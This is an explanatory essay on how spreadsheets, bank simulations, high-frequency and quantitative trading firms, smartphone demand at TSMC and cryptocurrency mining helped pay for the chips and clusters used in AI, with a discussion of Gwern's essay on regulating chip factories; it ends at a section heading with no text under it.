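Banks run simulations much like those of weapons laboratories and oil companies, but the spreadsheet, a far simpler program, did more for computing than any other financial software. It gave businesses a reason to buy personal computers, and those sales helped pay for the general-purpose processors that most AI researchers used until about 2010. Trading companies later spent heavily to react to prices slightly sooner than their rivals, mostly on equipment that was of little use to AI. More recently, some of them have bought large clusters of GPUs, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek started out using one of these clusters.

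### VisiCalc, Lotus 1-2-3 and the personal computer

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each containing a number or a formula that refers to other cells. When a manager changes the price of a product, the program recalculates sales, profit and every other figure that depends on it. Dan Bricklin thought of the electronic spreadsheet while studying at Harvard Business School, and he and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc for the Apple II, an early home computer. Their publisher shipped the first copy on 17 October 1979 and had shipped 1,293 by the end of the month, according to *VisiCalc 1979*. Sales passed 200,000 within two years.

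Many customers bought an Apple specifically to run VisiCalc, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software*. The museum (2004) credits the program with selling tens of thousands of Apple IIs in its introduction to an interview with Dan Fylstra, co-founder of VisiCalc's publisher.

Lotus 1-2-3, which came out for the IBM PC in January 1983, reached a larger market. It combined a spreadsheet with charts and a simple database. According to a column on MacSurfer, it cost $495, on top of $3,000 to $5,000 for the computer. Lotus sold 175,000 copies in the first year, according to doc.surf, and Rifkin (2024) puts its 1983 revenue at $53 million. The two figures are consistent, since they imply that Lotus received about $300 a copy and dealers kept the rest. Revenue roughly tripled in 1984, to $156 million.

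If everyone who bought 1-2-3 in its first year had also bought a PC to run it on, they would have spent between $525 million and $875 million on computers, at least ten times what Lotus earned. The spending that 1-2-3 actually caused was lower, because some buyers already had a PC and others would have bought one anyway for writing letters or keeping accounts. Mitch Kapor, who co-created 1-2-3, told The Register (2013) that people were buying PCs to learn it. He is not a neutral source, but his account is plausible because few businesses would spend thousands of dollars on a computer without a program they wanted to run on it.

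Every IBM PC contained an Intel processor, so these sales helped pay for the development of better chips. Spreadsheet users also wanted those chips, because a large spreadsheet took noticeable time to recalculate. Much of that work has to happen in order. In a ten-year forecast, for example, each year's opening balance is the previous year's closing balance, so one fast processor would finish sooner than a hundred simple ones, which would mostly wait for one another's results. Spreadsheet users therefore paid for faster general-purpose processors and had no use for anything like a neural network chip.

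AI researchers could not have created a market of this size. Gold Hill's Lisp ran on the same computer as 1-2-3 and cost the same, but by 1986 it had sold only about a thirtieth as many copies as 1-2-3 sold in its first year. AI got cheap general processors from the office market, and later the PC itself, with slots where video game players and then researchers plugged in graphics cards. 1-2-3 was probably only one of the reasons Microsoft and Intel became dominant, though the MacSurfer columnist believes it started their dominance alone. IBM's name also reassured businesses, and other useful programs soon followed. Without spreadsheets, offices would probably have bought personal computers somewhat later, and Intel would have had less to spend on its next few processors.

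### Pricing by simulation

Banks sell contracts whose value depends on future prices. One contract might pay the amount by which a share's average price over the next year exceeds $100. Simple contracts have exact formulas, but for many complicated ones a bank has to estimate the value by simulation, using the Monte Carlo method:

1. Start with today's share price.
2. For each trading day, change the price by a random amount. The bank sets the typical size of these changes from how much it expects the share to fluctuate, and their average from interest rates.
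3. After 250 days, calculate the average price and the payment that the contract would make.
4. Repeat this N times with new random numbers, average the payments, and reduce the result to allow for a year's interest.

Each run of steps 1 to 3 is a path. The payments vary from path to path, so their average contains an error that shrinks as N grows. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single payment, which measures how widely the payments spread around their average. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent amounts add up, so the sum of N payments has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N²:

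variance of the average = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N

typical error = σ / √N

If σ is $20, the typical error is 20 cents with 10,000 paths and 2 cents with a million, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many paths.

The paths don't affect one another, so a GPU can simulate thousands at once, just as it colours thousands of pixels. It also needs to store only the current price and a running total for each path. An FPGA, a chip whose circuits a buyer can rewire after manufacture, also suits the work because an engineer can lay out the calculation as a production line, in which one circuit draws a random number for one path while the next updates the price on another. But the engineer may have to change the circuits when the bank changes the contract, while a GPU only needs a new program.

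ATI's 16-fold speedup of a risk simulation in 2006 required programmers to fit the GPU, the main processor and the software closely together, according to GfxSpeak, and programs that most customers could use were still some way off. A bank can use the extra speed to run 16 times as many paths in the same time, but this only cuts the error to a quarter, because the error falls with the square root of the number of paths. Alternatively, it can get the same accuracy in a sixteenth of the time, which matters to a trader who is waiting to quote a price.

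Banks publish little about their hardware, so it is hard to establish how much they later gained from GPUs and FPGAs or how many they bought. A rough calculation suggests that the orders were not enormous. Suppose a bank has 100,000 contracts and simulates 100,000 paths for each, with 250 daily steps per path and 50 arithmetic operations per step. To find out how much it could lose, it repeats all this for 1,000 possible changes in interest rates and share prices. The total is

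100,000 × 100,000 × 250 × 50 × 1,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations

Game cards from 2012 could each perform a trillion operations a second on suitable work. Four such GPUs would finish the calculation in under nine hours. Some risk calculations require simulations inside simulations. If these took a hundred times as much arithmetic, the bank would need 400 GPUs, about 2% of the number in the Titan supercomputer.

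All these inputs are invented, and a bank that wants answers in minutes needs far more chips than one that can wait overnight. Banks mostly needed circuits that game players and simulation centres had already paid for. Nvidia gained a few banks as customers for its data-centre cards, but AI would probably have developed in much the same way without them.

### The race to react first

High-speed traders have a different requirement for their computers, which must react to price changes before competitors do. Two products, ES and SPY, follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. ES is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY is a fund whose shares trade on exchanges in and around New York. Their prices move almost in step over an hour, but the correlation disappears over a millisecond because one price has usually moved on news before the other. A trader who sees ES rise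 can sell ES and buy SPY before the price of SPY catches up.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, examined these gaps using records directly from the exchanges, accurate to the millisecond. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Trading companies bought faster equipment during those years, but the gaps were as profitable at the end as at the beginning despite this competition.

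Suppose ES jumps and leaves SPY 5 cents too cheap. Whoever buys 1,000 shares of SPY first makes $50, before costs. The profit is the same whether the buyer takes 50 milliseconds or 5, as long as nobody else buys sooner. When every company buys faster equipment, the gap closes sooner but still starts at 5 cents.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* traces the problem to exchanges processing orders continuously, one at a time. Even when everybody sees the same public news at once, one order has to come first. Budish and his co-authors consider the spending on speed socially wasteful and propose that exchanges instead collect orders and auction them at intervals, for example every tenth of a second. A company one millisecond faster than its rivals would then benefit from its speed only when news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, about 1% of the time. Otherwise, it would have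 to offer a better price.

Distance accounts for much of the delay. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in air and 200 in a glass fibre. Chicago is roughly 1,200 kilometres from the exchanges near New York, so a signal needs at least 6 milliseconds through a straight fibre and 4 by radio. By 2011 the median gap was hardly longer than that. Shortening a cable's route by 100 kilometres saves half a millisecond each way, so trading companies paid for straighter cables and for chains of radio masts.

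Races within a single exchange are much shorter. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill identified losers as well as winners by using records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found about one race per minute per share, most often lasting between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. Light travels only one kilometre through fibre in 5 millionths of a second, so a company that wants to win has to put its computers in or very near the exchange's building.

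The decision to trade takes little arithmetic. The program reads a price, subtracts another, and sends an order if the difference is large enough. An ordinary computer spends most of the time moving the message from the network card through memory to the program and back. Special network cards skip some of these steps. An FPGA that reads directly from the cable can skip nearly all of them and start processing a message before it has fully arrived. Engineers care about the slowest responses as well as the average, because prices tend to move when the most messages arrive. Jane Street, a trading company, describes software that processes millions of messages a second on a single processor core, which leaves less than a millionth of a second for each.

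GPUs were a poor choice for this because they work efficiently when they receive thousands of similar tasks together, and collecting the tasks takes time. Raina and colleagues needed 20 milliseconds for one large matrix multiplication, nearly three times as long as the median price gap between ES and SPY lasted in 2011.

Very little of the hardware that high-speed traders used helped AI. Training a neural network requires a lot of arithmetic and links that carry a lot of data, but a delay of a few millionths of a second on a single message rarely matters. The fast InfiniBand links in AI clusters came from supercomputer centres. The design of the FPGAs that trading companies bought did not depend on traders either, because manufacturers also sold those chips to many other industries, such as telecommunications. A straight cable from Chicago to New York does not help train models elsewhere.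 AI benefited more from the trading companies themselves, which had large profits and employed engineers who knew how to get the most out of hardware.

### Why trading companies bought GPUs

Trading companies used FPGAs and ASICs, chips designed for a single task, when speed mattered most, but they now compete over computing power for machine learning, according to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*. A neural network that predicts prices over hours or days must find faint patterns in a very large amount of data, but it doesn't have to produce a prediction within a microsecond. Jane Street's *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning* describes market data as mostly noise, with patterns that change after events such as pandemics and elections. The company's own trades also alter the prices it is trying to predict.

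The square root from Monte Carlo pricing helps explain why finding a pattern in noisy results takes so much data. Suppose a pattern earns one cent per trade on average, while the result of each trade varies by about a dollar. After N independent trades, the measured average is uncertain by $1/√N. The pattern begins to stand out from chance only after 40,000 trades, when the uncertainty has fallen to half a cent. A company that tests many patterns needs even more data, because some will look profitable by luck.

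### High-Flyer's 10,000 GPUs

In 2021, High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to choose its trades, built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. By Nvidia's ratings, that many A100s can perform about 3,100 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly 90% of the peak of Summit, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018. High-Flyer founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of both companies, describes the cluster's design in detail.

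Nvidia sold a ready-made server, the DGX-A100, with eight GPUs joined by very fast links. High-Flyer instead bought A100s that fit into PCIe slots, the standard sockets for expansion cards, and put eight in each of about 1,250 ordinary servers. An and colleagues compared this cluster with one of the same size built from DGX-A100s. The prices below are relative.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Nvidia's DGX design |
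|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit speed per GPU, in trillions of operations a second | 220 | 263 |
| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

High-Flyer thus gave up about a sixth of the speed but paid half as much. Two thirds of the saving came from the servers and one third from the network. The 1,250 servers drew about 3.1 megawatts instead of 5.3.

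The cheaper network was good enough because most models people trained in 2021 had fewer than a billion weights, so a whole model fitted on one GPU. Each GPU could train its own copy on different examples, and after every step the GPUs only had to combine their adjustments to the weights. At two bytes per weight, the adjustments for a billion weights come to two gigabytes. Each server's network card carried 25 gigabytes a second, so sending them once took 0.08 seconds. For a language model with 100 billion weights, the same transfer would take 8 seconds. Its weights alone would also need 200 gigabytes, while each GPU had 40, so the GPUs would have to share one copy and exchange data constantly.

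High-Flyer's engineers made up for some of the missing hardware with software. They wrote a program called HFReduce, which combined the adjustments on the servers' main processors while the GPUs kept calculating. It was faster than Nvidia's library on these servers. The engineers also divided the network into two zones, each with about 600 GPU servers, and linked the zones with only a few cables. Their scheduling software allowed at most one job at a time to run across both zones and arranged it so that only one pair of servers communicated between them.

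The engineers had left room in the original design for NVLink connections between pairs of GPUs, and they added them when large language models became important. DeepSeek used the cluster for its early language models.

The fund bought only products that were already on sale, including GPUs from Nvidia, processors from AMD and InfiniBand equipment from Mellanox. An and colleagues considered many older supercomputers unsuitable for training neural networks because those machines concentrated on 64-bit arithmetic and lacked 16-bit circuits. But they thought AI engineers could learn from how the machines connected thousands of processors. They calculated that renting from a cloud company for about two years could cost as much as buying a cluster.

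DeepSeek therefore got a finished machine from High-Flyer, the people who had built it, and the money to continue. Without High-Flyer, DeepSeek would have had to raise that money from investors and find GPUs after the United States restricted exports of the A100 to China in 2022. It might still have started, but probably later and with less computing power. This is the clearest case of financial trading helping an AI developer, though the trading profits did not pay for any new kind of chip.

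### XTX Markets, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading

Trading companies in Europe and America now have larger clusters than High-Flyer had in 2021. XTX Markets, a London company with 300 employees, reports more than 25,000 GPUs, or over 80 per employee. It uses them to forecast the prices of more than 53,000 shares, bonds, currencies and other financial products. It gave the same GPU figure in January 2025, when XTX Markets (2025) announced plans to spend more than €1 billion on data centres in Kajaani, Finland. Its chief technology officer said the company's needs had outgrown the space it could lease. Since then, its reported storage has grown from 650 petabytes to over 1,000 petabytes.

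The first building in Kajaani opened in November 2026 with 22.5 megawatts for computing equipment, according to LeapRate's *XTX Markets Opens Finland Data Centre* (2026). XTX has spent over €400 million on construction and expects to open a second building in 2027. It has started on a third, but delays in getting permits to acquire land have left that building's electricity supply uncertain.

Jane Street is expanding faster. In 2025, eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries* guessed that the firm might own 5,000 GPUs. 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that in 2026 Jane Street gave the number as "tens of thousands" and that its co-head of technology, Ron Minsky, expected hundreds of thousands before long. It also reports that the firm wanted to build data centres with another 100 to 200 megawatts to train its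 own models.

In the meantime Jane Street rents GPUs. In April 2026 it committed about $6 billion to CoreWeave, which rents them out, and bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares. In September it signed a five-year contract worth about $13 billion with Crusoe, a similar company, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story summarised in Reuters' *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026).

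Hudson River Trading, one of Jane Street's main competitors, agreed to pay CoreWeave several billion dollars over several years for Nvidia's B200 GPUs and its newer Vera Rubin systems. CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) does not give the number of GPUs. More computing lets trading firms handle larger trades over longer periods, according to 智通财经's *CoreWeave(CRWV.US)再获金融巨头订单* (2026). In the same report, Kevin Lee, Hudson River's head of research, said it also lets his researchers try more ideas.

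### How small finance is beside the cloud companies

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with as much computing power as about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading GPU of 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If each of XTX's GPUs were as fast as an H100, they would make up about 0.13% of that total. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s have the 16-bit speed of about 3,200 H100s, or less than 0.02% of the total. Jane Street's "tens of thousands" of GPUs would make up less than 0.5% even if it had 90,000 H100s. Epoch AI calculated that five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. That 71% equals roughly 14 million H100s, more than 500 times XTX's cluster.

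Spending figures also suggest that trading companies are a small part of the market. Jane Street's contract with Crusoe comes to $2.6 billion a year. Assuming its $6 billion commitment to CoreWeave also runs for five years, the two total $3.8 billion a year, just under a tenth of Jane Street's record $39.6 billion in trading revenue for 2025. But that is only about half of 1% of the $800 billion or more that companies were expected to invest in data centres in 2026, a figure cited in *Millennium & Point72 adding data centre expertise amidst questions over hedge funds' strategies* (Butcher, 2026). The comparison is loose, because rent also covers electricity and the cloud company's profit. Butcher lists two more trading companies with their own data centres, Jump Trading and QRT. Even if several such companies spent as much as Jane Street, the whole industry would probably account for only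 a few per cent of data-centre investment. By contrast, Nvidia's four or five largest customers supplied about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Trading companies' share is too small to give them much influence over chip design. They may matter more to the smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave once depended on Microsoft for over 70% of its sales and has looked for customers in finance to reduce that dependence. The Jane Street contract helped Crusoe attract investors, according to Bloomberg's sources. Both cloud companies can use such money to build data centres that AI developers may later rent. But for now, traders and AI developers are bidding for the same scarce chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year, and attributed this mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

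## Smartphones and the most advanced chip factories

TSMC used a 7-nanometre process to make the A100 GPUs that High-Flyer bought in 2021. It had used the same process for iPhone chips since 2018. The A100 took nothing from the design of a phone chip and was about ten times as large, but phone buyers had paid for much of the factory, and TSMC's engineers had spent nearly two years removing faults from the process by the time Nvidia released the A100.

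### What a new factory costs

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch the wafer or add material to it. A new process node needs finer patterns, which usually require more steps and more expensive machines. A lithography machine cost about $40 million in 2009, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, a 2012 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, who has since revised it. The extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC introduced in later versions of its 7-nanometre process cost well over $100 million each. TSMC will not adopt their successors until 2030, when it expects the cost to suit mass production, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

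Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, noticed that the cost of chipmaking tools doubled every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law or Moore's second law. The costs of whole factories in Gwern's essay rise more slowly: $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007, $5 billion in 2010, and more than $32 billion for a plant that TSMC plans for 2028. That is a doubling about every seven years. Doubling every four years would have brought the cost to about $270 billion by 2028. The comparison is rough because the factories differ in size and the figures aren't adjusted for inflation.

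Factory costs also stopped rising for a while. VLSI Research, a consultancy, estimated that a factory cost about $2 billion in 2003, the same as in the late 1990s. Machines had meanwhile become faster, handling 40 to 50 wafers an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s. A manufacturer can afford a more expensive factory if the factory produces enough additional chips and the manufacturer can sell them.

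A factory for the 2-nanometre node costs $28 billion, by one estimate. If it processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, it has to recover about $9,300 on each of its three million wafers. If customers order only a tenth as many, that rises to about $93,000.

### Why small chips suit a new process

Some chips on every wafer fail because of dust or an error in one of the steps. The share that work is called the yield. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A contains AD defects on average. The probability that it has none is

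yield = e^(−AD)

A phone chip covers about 1 square centimetre and a large AI chip about 8. A standard 30-centimetre wafer has room for about 640 phone chips or 64 large AI chips. For illustration, assume that D is 0.5 when a process is new and 0.1 when it is mature, and that a wafer costs $30,000, the rumoured price at 2 nanometres.

| | Phone chip | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, new process | 61% | 2% |
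| Working chips per wafer, new process | 388 | 1 |
| Cost per working chip, new process | $77 | about $26,000 |
| Yield, mature process | 90% | 45% |
| Working chips per wafer, mature process | 579 | 29 |
| Cost per working chip, mature process | $52 | about $1,000 |

By waiting for the mature process, the phone company saves a third of the cost per chip and the AI company saves 96%.

Designers can reduce this disadvantage by including spare parts on the chip. Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with seven of Cell's eight small processors switched on, because too few chips came out with all eight working. Nvidia's H100 has 144 groups of processors, and the main version uses 132. If an AI chip can work despite any single defect, its yield becomes e^(−AD) × (1 + AD), which is 9% on the new process and 81% on the mature one. A working chip from the new process then costs about $5,100, which is far too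 much for a game card but could be acceptable to a company that sells its chips for $30,000. AI companies therefore have less reason to wait for a mature process than they did when their chips were cheap.

Engineers reduce D by examining failed chips and tracing the faults to particular machines or steps, so a large order gives them more to learn from. In many industries, costs fall as more units are made, and Gwern cites a 2013 study that found this pattern in 62 technologies. The essay also gives an example from the 1940s, when engineers in Princeton were building one of the first modern computers. More than half of its 3,474 vacuum tubes were 6J6s, which manufacturers had produced in huge numbers during the war. The engineers learned that such ordinary tubes were often more reliable than expensive ones advertised as long-lasting.

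Large orders also keep the factory busy. At the mature yield, 200 million phone chips a year need about 345,000 wafers, well over half of what the $28 billion factory can process. Half a million AI chips need only about 17,000 wafers. If those AI chips alone had to pay for the factory over five years, each would cost $11,200 more, compared with about $320 in a full factory. A smaller factory would cost less, but the company would still have to develop the manufacturing process.

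### TSMC's bet on the iPhone

In 2013 TSMC committed $10 billion to factory capacity at the 20-nanometre node on the promise that Apple would use it. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) quotes TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, as saying, "I bet the company, but I didn’t think I would lose." Apple's first chip from these lines, the A8, came out in 2014. Apple paid TSMC only about $2 billion that year, so the bet depended on later orders. Apple's annual spending at TSMC reached $24 billion in 2025, and its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 9% to a peak of 25%.

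Apple was a particularly useful customer because it wanted a better chip for new iPhones every September. Its customers therefore paid for one new process after another, whereas PlayStation 3 buyers had paid only to make an old design cheaper. Apple could also take most of the early output of a new process. AppleInsider reports that Apple once bought all of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, which left rivals unable to get such chips.

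Apple still orders chips in very large numbers. TSMC's Arizona site alone will make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *蘋果成台積電亞利桑那最大客戶 2026年迎逾1億顆美製晶片* (2026). Other companies use TSMC's production lines too, especially once a process is no longer new. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and it says this variety smooths out demand and keeps its factories full.

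### How long AI chips waited

The table compares the first phone chip made on each TSMC node with Nvidia's first major data-centre GPU on the same node. Dates are for first sales or deliveries, except where the table gives a launch event or a plan.

| Node family | First phone chip | First major Nvidia data-centre GPU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | Apple A12, September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 20 months |
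| 5 nm | Apple A14, October 2020 | H100, October 2022 | 2 years |
| 3 nm | Apple A17 Pro, September 2023 | Rubin, planned for the second half of 2026 | almost 3 years |
| 2 nm | Apple A20 Pro, unveiled September 2026 | none yet | – |

Huawei announced a 7-nanometre phone chip shortly before Apple did, but Apple's phones reached customers first. Nvidia's GPUs moved to 3 nanometres long after phone chips because Nvidia skipped the node for one generation. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains that Nvidia made its Blackwell GPUs with an improved process that TSMC counts as part of the 5-nanometre family, while Apple and the phone chip company MediaTek were using 3 nanometres.

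Phones again reached 2 nanometres before Nvidia's chips. 권 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* that Apple presented the A20 Pro with the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September 2026. TSMC (2026) reported that the 2-nanometre node brought in 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of that year and 8% in the third. But the wait for AI chips is getting shorter. AMD designed its MI455X with 2-nanometre parts and planned to release it in the second half of 2026, within months of Apple's chip. TSMC has also developed a later process, A16, mainly for data-centre processors, so AI chips may well use it before phones do.

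AI orders have already led TSMC to keep adding capacity at a node for longer than it used to. It usually stopped once a node had reached its planned size, but at 3 nanometres it is adding factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, as 张 reports. TSMC does not say how much of the extra capacity is for AI, but AI is probably the main reason for it, because TSMC's revenue from data-centre and computer chips is growing much faster than its revenue from phone chips.

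Without smartphones, Nvidia would probably have had to wait longer for each new node. Smartphones brought in about half of TSMC's revenue in the years when it developed its 7- and 5-nanometre processes. Samsung, the other foundry with advanced processes, also relied on phones. Intel used money from personal computers to lead the industry in manufacturing until about 2017, but it made few chips for other companies. AI chips would still have improved without smartphones, since Nvidia's tensor cores and lower-precision arithmetic did not require a new node. But each GPU would have had fewer transistors or used more power.

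### From phones to data centres

TSMC divides its revenue by the kind of product its chips go into. Its high-performance computing category includes AI chips.

| Period | Smartphones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49% | 30% |
| 2020 | 48% | 33% |
| 2021 | 44% | 37% |
| 2022 | 39% | 41% |
| 2023 | 38% | 43% |
| 2024 | 35% | 51% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 32% | 55% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 26% | 61% |
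| Second quarter of 2026 | 22% | 66% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | 68% |

The annual shares come from TSMC's reports, and the end-of-2025 shares come from TSMC (2026). For early 2026, AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* gives the computing share and an 11% fall in phone revenue, which implies a phone share of about 26%.

High-performance computing overtook phones in 2022, but AI did not yet account for most of it. Tom's Hardware notes that the category also covers processors for personal computers and games consoles. It includes Apple's Mac chips too, according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*. In 2025 Nvidia accounted for only about a third of the category.

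Phone companies kept spending. They supplied 21% of TSMC's $46.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $9.8 billion. That is more than TSMC's average quarterly revenue from all its customers in 2019, which was less than $9 billion.

Nvidia overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025. TSMC identifies its two biggest customers only as "client A" and "client B", according to a Taiwan News article reposted on the SemiWiki forum. Client A paid 726.9 billion Taiwan dollars ($23.2 billion). Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies client A as Nvidia and puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's revenue at 19%, up from 12% in 2024. Client B, presumably Apple, paid about 645 billion Taiwan dollars, or 17% of revenue, less than the 20% Kundojjala and colleagues had estimated before TSMC published its figures.

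Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has confirmed that Nvidia has overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer, TechSpot reported. He said Nvidia had also been the largest in the era of the personal computer, according to PCGamesN's *Nvidia beats Apple to become chipmaker TSMC's biggest customer*. Nvidia sold mostly graphics chips then, so game players helped pay for TSMC's factories before phone owners did.

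### Gwern's case for regulating factories

Gwern examines whether governments could slow computing by regulating a few chip factories. Emulating a human brain would take an enormous amount of computing, while writing an intelligent program from scratch might take much less. If it does, slower progress in chips would delay emulation more. Gwern does not argue that governments should slow computing, and warns that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

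Each generation of chip factory costs more than the last, so fewer companies can afford to build one. Gwern cites a 2012 presentation in which the engineer Luca Benini counted 20 manufacturers at the old 130-nanometre node and only five at 22 or 20 nanometres. Benini called this a "market volume wall", meaning that only the products with the largest sales would use the most advanced technology.

Chipmakers would struggle to avoid regulation by making chips in secret. A factory can have hundreds of thousands of square feet of clean rooms and draw 60 megawatts of power, and it needs highly specialised suppliers. Gwern contrasts this with illegal drugs, which people can make in small laboratories with old methods. The industry has become even more concentrated since 2012. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC had 69.9% of the world's foundry sales in 2025, up from 64.4% a year earlier, while second-placed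 Samsung had 7.2%.

Gwern also uses accidents to show how fragile such an industry is. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives. The storage company Backblaze had been paying 4 cents per gigabyte and did not get that price again until September 2013. Prices did not return to their old trend. In August 2013 a dollar bought 23 gigabytes, compared with the 40 Gwern had predicted after allowing for a delay of about two years. One reader of the essay had expected a quick return to the trend, because the floods had not stopped research or made drives more expensive to manufacture. The number of drive makers had also fallen to three, and customers were moving to tablets, so the floods probably caused only part of the slowdown.

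### What readers and later events added

The most serious objection to limiting chips is political. Gwern compares chips to nuclear weapons, which have spread to far fewer countries than experts once feared. A reader replied that the treaty against their spread suited the five powers allowed to keep them, whereas a limit on chips would hurt every country that signed, including those that only buy computers, and give an advantage to any country that stayed out. Gwern answered that outsiders would have to surpass existing factories, not just copy them, to keep Moore's law going. He still considers it very unlikely that China would agree to a limit.

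The United States later took advantage of the industry's concentration without a worldwide agreement. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Huawei still sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China in 2023, five years after Apple's first phone with a 7-nanometre chip. Some of that delay predates the restrictions, so the gap is not a clean measure of their effect. The restrictions also held back one country while TSMC's other customers continued to get faster chips, which is much easier than slowing the whole world.

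Other readers questioned the economics. One argued that investors would rebuild a lost factory if they expected a good return, whatever the size of its previous owner. Another thought that many customers would pay ten times as much for processors if they had to, so a luxury market could support the industry. Gwern replied that such an increase would be catastrophic for data centres, and noted that the most expensive Intel processor in an online shop cost about $1,050. Cloud and AI companies now pay tens of thousands of dollars for a GPU. The second reader was right that a market could exist at much higher prices, although the buyers are mostly companies that expect to earn the money back.

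Another reader doubted that slower chips would change which kind of AI came first, and thought they would more likely delay both. The growth of neural networks supports this view, because the leading AI systems need thousands of the most advanced chips even though they are not brain emulations. Restricting chip factories would therefore slow the kind of AI that Gwern expected such restrictions to favour.

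AI companies have also got past Benini's wall, though they sell fewer chips than phone companies. Their chips are so large that, in the yield example above, ten million of them need as many wafers as 200 million phone chips. In January 2026 analysts expected TSMC to receive $33 billion from Nvidia that year and $27 billion from Apple, according to MacRumors' *Nvidia Overtakes Apple as TSMC's Biggest Customer* (2026). Both figures may be too low, since they imply total revenue of about $150 billion and TSMC now expects growth that would bring revenue to about $176 billion. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Nvidia's orders have to cover materials, wages and profit as well as new factories, but the orders of Nvidia and other AI companies combined are probably large enough to pay for a new node without phones.

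This makes it easier to regulate AI hardware separately. In 2012 a government that wanted to slow the most advanced factories would have disrupted mostly phones and personal computers. A government can now limit the performance of individual chips, as the American export rules do, without restricting phone chips. But AI money is also paying for more factories in more places. Over the next few years TSMC plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. It is also considering Texas and discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's factory project. TSMC insists on operating any factory it uses there, so production may spread to more countries while TSMC still controls most of it.

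## Cryptocurrency mining

Unlike phone companies, which gave TSMC large orders on a regular schedule, cryptocurrency miners bought graphics cards in two sudden waves, in 2017–2018 and 2020–2022, and then largely stopped. At the height of the second wave they helped push some cards to more than twice their list price, but there is little sign that this money led to better GPUs. AI companies gained more from the buildings and electricity connections that miners had acquired.

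### Guessing hashes

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose records many computers keep jointly, without a bank. Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of payments to the record. They use a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a number that looks random. A miner combines the new payments with an arbitrary number and applies the function. If the result is below a set target, the miner wins newly created coins. If not, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again.

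Nobody knows a faster method than guessing. If one hash in a billion is low enough, finding it takes a billion attempts on average, but anyone can check it with one calculation. The software adjusts the target so that somebody wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. A miner's average income is therefore

income per day = R × h/H

where R is the value of all the coins paid out in a day, h is the miner's guesses per second, and H is the total for all miners. If every miner doubles h, nobody earns more. As in high-speed trading, speed pays only if rivals are slower. When the coin's price doubles, R doubles immediately, but H grows only as fast as miners can get more machines. Until it catches up, each machine earns more than before, so miners rush to buy.

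Guesses do not depend on one another, so early Bitcoin miners moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, which can try many at once. But Bitcoin's hash function is a short, fixed series of operations that needs hardly any memory. An ASIC can contain many copies of a circuit for those operations and nothing else. ASICs have displaced GPUs in Bitcoin mining since 2013, according to research cited in Wilson's *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (2022). Bitcoin ASICs cannot train neural networks or do any other useful work.

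### Why Ethereum miners bought game cards

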